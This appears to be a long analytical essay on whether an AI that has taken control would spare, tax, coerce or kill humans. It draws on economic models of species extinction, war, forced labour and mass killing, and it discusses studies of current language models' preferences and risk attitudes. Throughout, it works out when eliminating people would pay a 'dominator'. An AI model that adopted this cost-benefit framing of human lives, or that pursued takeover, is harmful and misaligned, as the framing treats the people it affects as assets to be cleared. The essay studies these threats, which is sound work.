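At a 2% return, the owner keeps a quarter of K. Cutting the herd from 50,000 to 25,000 gives him 25,000 animals to sell, and the proceeds earn the price of 500 animals a year, while his harvest falls by only 250. Selling the remaining 25,000 would also earn him the price of 500 a year, but he would give up a harvest of 750. At 4%, that sale would earn the price of 1,000 a year, which is more than the harvest, so he sells them all.

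Clark also allowed for the cost of hunting. Write F(x) for the herd's yearly growth, p for the price of an animal, and c(x) for the cost of catching one when x are alive. The owner's rule becomes

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = ρ

Animals are easier to catch when there are more of them, so c′ is negative and the new term adds to the return on leaving animals alive. Clark concluded that extinction is most profitable if the owner can profit from catching even the last animals and the discount rate is far enough above r.

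The return on other investments may have to be somewhat above r before the owner sells the whole herd, as an invented example shows. Suppose the profit on each animal rises steadily from 0.5 when the herd is almost gone to 10 when the habitat is full. With r still at 4%, a herd of 14,000 grows by about 482 animals a year, which sell for a profit of 1.83 each, or about 881 in total. Selling the whole herd would raise only about 16,310, because the profit on each animal falls as the herd thins. The herd therefore earns 5.4% a year on what it would fetch, and no other herd size does noticeably better. The owner sells out only if he can earn more than that elsewhere.

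Clark applied his theory to blue whales, which breed slowly. The science journalist Cherfas, who reported on the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers were destroying their own livelihood until he read Clark. Money in the bank grows faster than the whale population, so a whaler does best to hunt until there is no profit left and then invest the money in something else, such as logging tropical timber. Cherfas adds that Japan could continue for longer because it bought ships cheaply from countries that were giving up whaling.

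### What can save the last animals, or doom them

Hunting often becomes unprofitable before the animals are gone. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) re-examines a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which the best plan wipes out species that breed slowly enough. In Smith's model, each extra fisherman catches less than the one before, even if there are just as many fish, so a small enough crew can always make a profit, however few fish remain. Sinn thought it more realistic that a fisherman's catch depends on how thinly the fish are spread. Suppose a crew costs 1,000 a week, each fish sells for 10, and the crew catches one in every 500 fish in the sea each week. It has to catch 100 fish a week to cover its costs, so fishing stops once 50,000 are left. With this change to Smith's model, extinction is never the best plan.

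Sinn acknowledges exceptions. Peruvian anchovies swim in dense schools, so catches may stay high until the stock is almost gone. A species may also become too scarce to recover while hunting it is still profitable.

*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that wiping out a stock close to the smallest viable size can be the most profitable choice at any discount rate, because the stock recovers so slowly. Suppose a herd dies out if it falls below 10,000, and any number above that grows at up to 4% a year. A herd of 10,001 needs about 270 years to reach the size the owner would like to keep. At a discount rate of only 1%, everything he could harvest after that is worth fewer than 6,000 animals today, so he sells all 10,001 now. A lower rate narrows the range of herd sizes at which he would sell them all, but doesn't eliminate it. The result holds only if hunting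 is still profitable below the viable size.

A large stock can be safe even from a very impatient owner. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper et al., 1979) shows that extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate if the stock starts out large enough and each extra animal harvested at the same time is worth less than the one before. For example, an owner who cares only about today but has no use for more than 500 animals a year will not exhaust a herd that grows by 1,000 a year.

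Lars Olson and Roy (1996) proved in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* that an owner can profit more from conserving a resource than from exhausting it even when the discount rate is above the stock's growth rate everywhere, provided that a larger stock makes harvesting profitable enough. In their numerical example, an extra unit of stock never grows by more than 37% in a period, yet at a discount rate of 45% the owner keeps the resource if the initial stock is large enough. At 47% he keeps it only if the initial stock is of middling size. A small stock is not worth rebuilding, and with a large one he has so little reason to leave much behind that he does better to take everything at once.

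An owner may also benefit from a living stock without harvesting it. *Aspects of Species Extinction* (Fisher, 1987) discusses one such case, wild plants whose genes may help breeders. If each living animal in the first example gave its owner a yearly benefit worth 1% of its price, he would act at a 4% discount rate as he would at 3% without that benefit. He would keep 12,500 animals instead of none.

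### From herds to people

Whalers sell the whales themselves, so a slow birth rate limits what they can earn by waiting. People produce goods every year, and the return on keeping them is their net yield divided by what the dominator would gain by clearing them away. In the first example of the accounting rule, this return was 3/50, or 6%, and it would be the same even if the population never grew. A low birth rate may therefore lead whalers to wipe out whales, but it doesn't give a dominator the same reason to clear people away.

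People also change their behaviour when they expect to lose what they produce. Thompson's condition for taxing instead of looting depends on this response, which a model of fish does not include.

A dominator that clears people away would mostly want their land, so habitat loss is a closer comparison than hunting. Fisher writes that most well-informed people think habitat loss threatens more species than hunting does. Habitat loss also weakens the protection that Sinn found, which is that hunters give up on the last few animals because they are hard to find. A farmer who drains a marsh can kill the frogs without having to find them. Likewise, people scattered in the mountains might be too much trouble to catch but still die if the dominator changed the climate or blocked the sunlight.

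Cropper's result about small stocks may apply better here. A modern economy needs many specialists, and if a war left too few of them, the survivors might take decades to produce a surplus again. Even a patient dominator that would have sustained a healthy population might decide that a ruined one was not worth sustaining.

### Why an undying agent may act as if it were impatient

Even a perfectly patient owner sells Clark's herd if the proceeds would grow faster in another investment. So even if a superintelligence is as patient as Thompson expects, its treatment of people also depends on how fast its other investments grow.

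Forethought estimates that robots could double in number about once a year, which implies an annual return of about 100%. At that rate, a population with a clearing value of 50 has to bring in more than 50 a year, after upkeep and guards, to be worth keeping. A population that brings in 3 a year falls far short.

Suppose this growth lasts ten years and the dominator can invest anything it gains in more robots. If it clears the people away now, its 50 grows to 51,200. If it keeps them and invests the 3 it receives at the end of each year, it has 3,069 after ten years. It also still has the people, but their future output is worth only 300, even if growth then stops and the discount rate falls to 1%.

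Land will not always be so useful to the dominator. If its robots lack some other input, such as computer chips, extra land adds little to their growth, so L is low. The 100% return on robots gives the dominator a reason to clear people away only if what they occupy can help produce more robots.

A high return may not last, either. When machines have filled the available space or run short of energy, they stop multiplying and ρ falls. If people are still alive by then and L has not risen too much, they may become a good investment even if they were a poor one during the boom.

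Because clearing people away is irreversible, there may be a reason to wait even during the boom. Fisher shows that a decision-maker who plans only on the average value of a piece of wild land is too quick to develop it if better information is on the way. The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose that clearing them away now would bring in 5 this year and 30 next year, while waiting a year would bring in nothing now and 30 next year. There is a one-in-five chance that the dominator will discover next year that the people are worth 100 alive, and otherwise they are worth nothing. Their expected value is 20, which is less than 30, so they seem not to be worth keeping. But if the dominator waits, it can keep them if they turn out to be valuable and clear them away if not, which gives it an average of

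0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44

next year. At a discount rate of 100%, this is worth 22 today. Clearing them away now is worth 5 + 15 = 20, so the dominator waits.

This protects people only while the dominator has something to learn from them that it cannot learn in another way, such as from records. Some needs recur. Fisher mentions that wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to the disease rust within about five years, so breeders have to return to wild varieties for new strains. People might be a source of ideas in the same way, although it is hard to say how long a superintelligence would need them.

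### When a longer future favours elimination

A dominator's patience helps a population that brings in more each year than any replacement would, but works against one that is a lasting expense. Suppose a population yields 4 a year and needs guards that cost 10 a year, and removing it would cost 100 more than its land is worth (L = −100). The dominator loses 6 a year by keeping these people. At a discount rate of 10%, these losses have a present value of 60, which is less than the net cost of removal, so the dominator keeps them. A more patient dominator, with a discount rate of 2%, values the losses at 300 and removes them.

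Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, found a similar effect in war. Rivals can avoid the damage of war by settling today. But if doing better than a rival today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, a working paper that a journal published in 2014, give a simple model. Two sides compete for a prize in every period. Neither trusts the other to disarm, so they spend eA and eB on arms each period even when they agree to share the prize. War destroys an amount D of the prize, once. The loser can never fight again, so the winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms. Let p be the discount factor. Fighting is worth more than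 settling to the two sides taken together when

p(eA + eB)/(1 − p) > D

The left-hand side is the present value of all the future arms spending that a war would save. It rises with p, while the damage on the right-hand side stays the same. When this condition holds, no division of the prize can satisfy both parties.

They tested the idea on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students had 100 points to allocate. If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round (50 less a fee of 30). If either chose to flip a coin, the winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing afterwards. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the match would continue. The students knew the probability of continuing, which served as p, when they chose. With these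 payoffs, flipping was better on average whenever p was above one-third.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students chose conflict far more often when they expected a longer future. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 made little difference, which fits the model, since both are above one-third. But the experimenters set the payoffs to make conflict profitable, so the results are good evidence that people notice this incentive and act on it, but much weaker evidence about how often it causes wars. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this incentive helps explain why the Allies in the Second World War kept fighting when Japan was seeking terms. The Allies wanted to crush the Axis powers so thoroughly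 that none could come back as Germany had after the First World War.

Patience can also make peace more expensive. In a version of the model where the sides choose how much to spend on arms, they spend more when they value the future more, because there is more to win. If a war destroys half of one period's prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles their spending. McBride and Skaperdas point out that enforceable disarmament agreements would remove the problem, and that valuing the future also gives the sides more reason to build institutions that could enforce them.

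A dominator has already won the contest, but it may still be paying for guards, and that spending plays the same role as spending on arms in the model. The main difference is in the prize. In the model, the prize survives the loser's removal, which is a reasonable assumption for land or minerals but not for goods that the population produces. A patient dominator therefore has most reason to eliminate people who occupy valuable land or resources, produce little, and need constant watching.

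### The cost of delay on a cosmic scale

An agent that wants to use as much of the universe as possible loses something by waiting, however patient it is. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to work out how much future life is lost when space colonisation starts later. He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10¹³ stars, assumed that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and allowed 10¹⁷ operations a second to simulate a human mind. That is enough for

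10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second.

As a share of what could still be reached, though, the loss is tiny. Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, a signal sent today can never reach anything that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. A signal sent a year later will fall short of that by about one light year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about

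3/(16.5 billion) ≈ one part in 5.5 billion

Ships travelling slower than light can reach a smaller volume, but delay removes about the same share of it. That share is nearly twice the illustrative figure used earlier for the loss from delay caused by sparing people, though the difference matters little to the argument.

If the matter and energy within reach set the final limit on growth, a larger stock of machines today mostly gets a dominator to the same limit sooner. A dominator that cares about the distant future would therefore gain far less from clearing people away than the ten-year example suggests, in which the dominator that did so ended up with many times more than the one that kept them. If clearing people away gave it 1% more machines, and machines doubled every year, it would be about five days ahead, which would add roughly one part in 400 billion to what it could eventually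 reach.

An indifferent dominator will still take the five days and compare people with other investments at the high rate, to see which makes its industry grow faster. A dominator that cares slightly about people may decide that five days are not worth their lives.

Bostrom himself put reducing the risk of catastrophe ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculated that reducing that risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A dominator that reasoned like this might accept a few years' delay for the sake of people it cared about only slightly, but it would be much less willing to accept a risk from them. A one-in-a-billion chance that they would completely ruin its plans would count as heavily as a delay of five and a half years.

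## What the dominator values and how fast its wants are satisfied

A dominator that cares slightly about people will spare them only if it cares even less about what it would have to give up to do so. That depends on how quickly its other wants are satisfied. A person gets much less from a fiftieth coat than from a second, but an agent that collects paperclips may want the trillionth paperclip as much as the first.

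### What a billionth is worth

A utility function u(R) gives the value an agent places on having resources R. If the function is linear, every extra unit of resources adds the same value. If it is concave, like a logarithm, each extra unit adds less than the one before. A bounded function never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however large R becomes.

Suppose a dominator will eventually control a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, or 10²⁰ stars. Giving up a billionth of its resources then means giving up one galaxy. The three functions below assign similar values to the first star but very different values to that galaxy.

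| Utility | u(R), with R in stars | Value of the first star | Loss from giving up one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 100 billion |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + R) | 0.69 | One billionth |
| Bounded | 1 − e^(−R) | 0.63 | Zero to about 43 billion billion decimal places |

Suppose the dominator values the population's survival at one millionth on the same scale. With logarithmic utility, their survival is worth a thousand times what it loses by sparing them, so it spares them. With bounded utility, it would give up all but about 14 of its stars to save them. With linear utility, it lets them die, and would spare them only if it valued them more than the best thing it could make from a hundred billion stars.

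A logarithmic dominator will also give up about the same share of its resources for people no matter how rich it becomes, while a linear one will give up only a fixed number of stars.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem sets how much an agent must care about a region before it might leave that region alone. The theorem applies to any of these functions. A nearly satisfied agent gains little from the resources it takes, so the theorem's condition for taking them is harder to meet.

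### Peaches and apples

A commenter under the Redwood Research post objected to Greenblatt's claim that slight concern could save people. The commenter imagined a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. He eats only peaches rather than filling 1% of his pantry with apples. Even if he gets tired of peaches, he may never buy an apple if it is only his tenth favourite fruit. The commenter concluded that an AI would spend a small share of its resources on people only if it had strongly diminishing returns from everything else, or a taste for variety.

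Greenblatt denied that he was assuming either. He expects an agent that will spend a billionth of its resources on people even after learning that it is extremely rich, rather than one that will give up only a fixed amount of value for them. He conceded that an agent concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare people just because they were already using some of it. But an agent can also care about how it acts. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

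The critic thought this described humans and parliaments better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Another objection in the same discussion was that Greenblatt expected a superintelligence to share the human habit of barely distinguishing large quantities from enormous ones, a habit that would damage its other abilities.

That objection treats a preference as a mistake. Someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy may fully understand how much they are turning down. The doubt about where an AI would get such a preference is harder to answer, since humans are still the main example of beings that have it.

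The critic also pointed out that a weak preference may not survive a long plan. Suppose a model chooses to preserve the Earth one time in ten when asked once. If preserving the Earth takes five separate decisions and the model makes each one afresh, it will go through with the plan one time in 100,000. A quick answer may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI would do over years, although an agent that keeps to its decisions would not have this problem.

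### A modest goal and the wish to be certain

Bounded goals are not necessarily safe, because an agent may keep acting after it seems to have achieved them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there really are ten, so it turns everything within reach into equipment that serves its goal. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

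If the AI is already 99.9999% certain, halving the remaining doubt would raise its expected utility by only 0.0000005. But if it values nothing else, it has no better use for the planet than building more cameras and computers to count paperclips.

One reply is that a sensible mind would not maximise at all. A commenter in the reading group cited the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people "satisfice", or settle for an answer that is good enough. Another answered that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone who wrote a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Both may be right, since an AI need not satisfice just because people do. Designers could also limit the energy, space or computing time the AI may use, but a third commenter noted that Bostrom considers such limits and still thinks the AI would be extremely hard to contain.

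It would help more if the AI also cared about people, even slightly. If extra certainty that it has met its goal is worth only half a millionth to the AI, then valuing people at one millionth is enough to stop it from taking their planet to get that certainty. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for an AI with a single goal. But an AI that values people this little would still kill them if it saw even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they would destroy its paperclips. An agent whose wants are almost fully satisfied has almost nothing to gain and a lot to lose, so it may leave people's land alone and still treat them as a threat.

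Before an AI has full control, bounded utility could make it easier to bargain with. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to approximate

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is wealth in dollars. An AI like this gets nearly all the satisfaction it can from its first few hundred dollars. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and it sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate when

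0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires an offer of about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that is worth about the same as 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely.

Forethought accepts that these deals would fail with an AI that was nearly certain of winning, and a dominator has already won. Because its utility is bounded, it would lose little by sparing people, but it still needs some reason to do so.

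### Mastery, hostility and improved people

A dominator might value a weaker population because it enjoys ruling it. Adam Smith thought that pride made men prefer slaves to free workers, even though he believed slave labour cost more. For a dominator like this, v is positive, but only while the population remains subject to it. Better machines would not remove the motive, because a ruler who wants people to bow to him would get little satisfaction from a robot bowing.

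This protection has two serious weaknesses. A ruler may get most of the enjoyment from a few thousand courtiers and have no use for billions more people. He also has a reason to keep his subjects poor, frightened or humiliated if that makes his power more obvious, so they could live much worse than people a dominator ignored.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, argues that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate, not from intelligence. This is a good reason not to assume that every superintelligence would want subjects. But an AI that learns from human writing might pick up the urge from us, and Omohundro's argument about resources doesn't depend on an AI having that urge.

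Hostility makes v negative. A dominator that wants people gone may kill them even when their work is valuable, as the Nazis killed people whose labour Germany needed. One that wants them to suffer would keep them alive. Greenblatt can imagine an AI developing strange preferences about people because they were so prominent in its training, though he thinks it would probably settle on something less specific after reflection. He also considers that an AI might harm people to threaten others who care about them, which would probably be worse than death.

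An AI might also be fond of something close to people. The critic in the peaches exchange argued that if very small motives can decide the Earth's fate, Greenblatt must also count small motives to fill it with law-abiding citizens or with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could easily keep people alive while doing something else with the planet. That works if the AI wants their land, but not if it wants different people, such as users who are always grateful for its help. Another commenter suggested that a simple imitation might satisfy such an AI, as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet.

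Respect for what people want would protect them better than fondness, but humans may not have much of that respect either. One commenter imagined a planet of beings who had decided, as a matter of conventional morality, to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many people would demand violent intervention. If he is right, our respect for weaker peoples depends partly on how much we approve of their values, and an AI that learned respect from us might have the same limit.

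### Rules against killing

A dominator might place no value on people's existence and still refuse to kill them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs trained on human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would see no reason to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone. If it later built more powerful AIs that maximised something, it would design their goals to keep those AIs from breaking its principles.

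In the accounting rule, an absolute prohibition removes stripping from the dominator's options instead of adding to v. Resource pressure then makes no difference, because the dominator won't kill people for their land, however much it is worth. Such a prohibition would be far more stable than affection, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

However, the rule protects people only from what it forbids. A dominator that follows a ban on killing might still take all their sunlight, if it regards their deaths as a side effect. It might also prevent births and wait about a century for the people to die out, as farmers reduced their herds of horses by not breeding replacements. A rule against interfering with people would forbid both, but the dominator would give up more by following it, because it could hardly use the Earth without interfering with them.

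### Payment from outside

Someone else might pay the dominator to keep people alive. This could work even if the dominator is indifferent to people and has linear utility, as long as the payment is larger than what it gives up.

The simplest case is trade with aliens. An AI could store copies of people's brains and sell them to any aliens it met later. Other proposals, such as evidential cooperation, don't require contact. In evidential cooperation, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose. If it is kind to beings those agents care about, it can expect them to do the same for what it cares about. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation.

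He also suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat humans kindly. An AI that had really taken over might be unable to rule out that it was in such a test. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance of this, and that the reward would be a ten-thousandth of a universe. The expected reward is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

of a universe, or ten times the billionth it would give up by sparing people. With a one-in-a-million chance, the expected reward would be only a tenth of what it gives up. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the people who would run the test need to have survived somewhere, with resources to give away.

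Soares writes in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that evidential cooperation has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it. He finds it plausible that an AI would sell brain copies to aliens, but doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask why the AI wouldn't leave them alone. As far as he can see, every plausible way for humanity to continue after an AI takeover involves something he would call death.

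Even buyers who care about humanity may not want what people want. A commenter on the Redwood Research post wrote that some might prefer a perfect frozen copy to a society that had spent millions of years in a shelter, and others might want a zoo. Stored copies would also let the AI wait and sell to the highest bidder, since it could rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted the original. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as killing them. He added that scanning everyone would delay the AI about as much as moving them into shelters, so storing copies would save very little time.

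Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his optimism came from trade and 40% from AIs that simply care. He agreed that the two are not independent. If powerful beings rarely care about weaker ones, the AI is less likely to spare people because it cares about them, and fewer buyers would pay it to spare them.

### What current AI models seem to value

Researchers can measure the preferences of today's AI models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The larger the model, the better a single ranking fitted its choices. The largest models showed circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1% of the time.

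Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing as worth more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also to changes in their values.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value models placed on a quantity, such as lives saved, often fitted a logarithmic curve. Diminishing returns from resources would protect people, but a dominator that valued people themselves this way would have a strong reason to save some of them and a much weaker one to save the rest. If it valued N people at ln(N), eight million survivors would be worth 70% as much to it as eight billion.

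In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the models' values are so consistent. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven with fixed alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of comparisons, or 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but the results do not suggest that larger models are always more coherent.

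A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models could do better work, but the prospect of getting what they said they preferred did not lead them to. Inferring how a model would use power from such rankings is therefore risky.

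Bets are another way to estimate the shape of a model's utility, because concave utility leads to caution, as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) explains. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested was risk-averse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found the same for all twelve models they asked to choose between investments. They also found that changing an option's place in the list, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred the others.

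Newer models seem less cautious. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the bet at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many recent models calculated the average payoff, whatever the prize. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so more capable models aren't always risk-neutral. These results may differ from Buchanan and Foster's partly because Buchanan and Foster limited models to a single output token, which left no room to calculate.

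If a future dominator treated galaxies as these models treat tokens, it would have linear utility, the worst case for a population it cares about only slightly. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do when they act for themselves. A model that maximises tokens in a game may just be treating the question as an arithmetic problem. None of the models in these studies has controlled a population, and an AI that did might have revised its values or handed power to a successor with different ones.

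Training can change these attitudes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described an AI with the bounded utility function that Forethought recommends, and trained four models to fit their descriptions. The models became more cautious, even on kinds of question not seen in training, though two changed much more than the others. Forethought acknowledges a huge gap between bets of this size and a real chance to rule the world.

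The training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer sooner rewards. Olson's roving bandit plunders people instead of taxing them because he has no stake in what they produce later. Training an AI to be satisfied with little could therefore, by making it less patient, make it more dangerous to people if it ever gained control of them.

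## Guards, resistance and the incentive to kill

The people a dominator rules can raise the guarding cost, g, by running away, working slowly, breaking tools or rebelling. The dominator may be able to lower g by paying them for good work or promising them freedom, but it could also eliminate the cost by killing them.

### Why force goes with hard work

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can both threaten a worker and pay her. He first spends money on guards, fences or friendly courts, which let him inflict harm f on a worker who refuses the job or runs away. He then offers a bonus w if the work succeeds and a punishment p if it fails. If she refuses, she gets u − f, where u is the value of her best alternative. If she accepts, she chooses her effort a, which the employer cannot see. Her effort equals the probability of success and lowers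 her payoff by c(a).

The contract has to meet two conditions. The gap between reward and punishment must equal what a little more effort costs her:

w + p = c′(a)

She must also do as well by accepting as by refusing, and the employer has no reason to offer more than that:

aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) = u − f

Combining the two gives the bonus:

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + u − f

Each extra unit of force therefore lets the employer cut the bonus by one unit. He pays the bonus only when the work succeeds, and hard work succeeds more often, so force is worth more to an employer who wants hard work. Suppose a threat would let him cut the bonus by £10, and the guards needed to make it believable cost £5 per job. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, the threat saves him £9 per job on average, so he makes the threat. If she succeeds three times in ten, it saves him only £3, so he doesn't.

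In the first case, he gains £4 and she loses £10. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in this model, even though it makes people work harder. High output on a slave plantation is therefore no evidence that slavery was efficient.

In the model, an employer uses less force on a worker with good alternatives, even though she is harder to keep. She needs a larger bonus, so he settles for less effort, and force then saves him less. More productive employers use more force, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive one.

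Historians have disagreed about whether a shortage of workers leads to more coercion or less. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in Western Europe, but later falls in population in Eastern Europe came with more forced labour. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but also improves their alternatives, which discourages it. They suggest that the second effect was weaker in the East because workers had fewer and weaker cities to escape to, while Western demand kept farm prices high. Under a single dominant power, workers would have nowhere to escape to, so only the first effect would remain and they could expect harsher treatment as their numbers fell.

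All this assumes that the employer cannot see how hard people work. If he can, he orders the efficient amount of work, but the formulas imply that he also uses more force, because each unit of force then saves him a full unit of pay instead of the fraction a. Perfect surveillance could leave workers worse off even if he never had to punish anyone.

### Tasks that suit force and tasks that suit reward

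Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Pain and close supervision can make people work hard, but they are much worse at making people work carefully, because fear and anger help with physical exertion and not with tasks that need thought. As an extreme example of the effect of fear, Fenoaltea cites an estimate that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

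At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slaves who mined gold in the Chocó region of Colombia often gained their freedom, but this is only an apparent exception for mining, because they worked loose deposits, which took more care than strength.

The amount of damage a resentful worker can do also matters. Fenoaltea estimates that in 1860 a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of animals, equipment, buildings and other property vulnerable to malicious damage, or a quarter of the average slave's price. A slave on a Roman vineyard tended about five iugera (roughly three acres) of vines, on land that had cost about 10,000 sesterces to plant and otherwise improve, five times the price of an ordinary slave. The Roman owner therefore had more reason to keep his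 workers content.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. A coerced worker who becomes more valuable to her master faces more force, so she has no reason to learn skills that only he can use, and may even gain by sabotaging his equipment. She still has reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere.

If a dominant power still needed people after machines took over heavy labour, it would probably need them for skill or judgment. On either explanation, it would then do better to rely more on rewards.

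### Letting people buy their freedom

The reward can be freedom. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, argues that Roman owners freed slaves often enough to give the others a reason to cooperate. The economist Ronald Findlay modelled this kind of bargain in 1975. In his model, an owner can get work out of a slave through supervision or payments, and the slave saves the payments until he can buy his freedom.

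Suppose a slave under close guard produces 20 a year, costs 8 to keep and takes 5 in guards, which leaves the owner 7. If the owner instead lets him keep 3 a year towards his freedom, he produces 25 and needs only 1 in guards. The owner now gets 25 − 8 − 1 − 3 = 13. If a slave's price is 60, the man can buy himself after twenty years, ignoring interest, and the owner can use the 60 to buy someone else. Paying beats guarding whenever

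payment < extra output + saving on guards

which here is 3 < 5 + 4.

The slave has to trust his owner, though. Under Roman law a slave's savings belonged to his master, who could take them at any time. Custom protected the slave, and so did his master's wish to keep the other slaves working for the same reward.

Such bargains were also rare on American plantations. Fenoaltea found that John McDonogh of New Orleans, a supposed example, ran a brickmaking and building business with highly skilled slaves. McDonogh refused $5,000 for a man whose freedom he had priced at $600, so he was probably acting partly from charity.

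A dominator that owns a whole population cannot buy a replacement for someone it frees. But the freed person has nowhere else to go, so the dominator taxes them instead of enslaving them. It will make this switch if people produce enough more as taxpayers than as slaves.

### Killing to keep a larger share

Productive workers can still be dangerous to a dominant power if they might claim part of what it owns. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a ruling group that may kill members of another group for this reason. Part of the country's income comes from labour, and the rest comes from natural resources such as oil, which need few workers. The ruling group would like to keep the resource income, but the other group has a claim on it that grows with its numbers. Killing reduces that claim but also destroys labour from which the rulers could have profited.

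To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and institutions divide resource income between them in proportion to population. The ruling group also taxes each member of the other group.

| Resource income per year | Tax per person | Share the rulers keep by killing the other group | Taxes they lose | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
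| 100 | 1.2 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

Before counting the cost and risk of the killing, a dominant power profits from killing the whole group when resource income per person is higher than the tax each victim would have paid. Large resources and unproductive workers both make this more likely.

A group may be in more danger after it has lost many people. In the last row, suppose a famine kills half of the other group. The 25 survivors are now a third of the population, so they claim 13.3 of the resource income but pay only 12.5 in tax. The rulers now have a reason to kill the group, which they didn't have before the famine.

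Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killings are most likely where resource income is large, labour is unproductive, society is polarised, and institutions limit how rulers can divide the income. The last condition matters because rulers who can't reduce a minority's guaranteed share in any other way have more reason to kill its members, even though the guarantee is meant to protect them.

The analyses of countries and of ethnic groups both support a role for oil, gas and diamonds in mass killings. But mass killings are rare, and resource-rich countries differ from others in many ways, so the evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for rulers' motives in any particular case.

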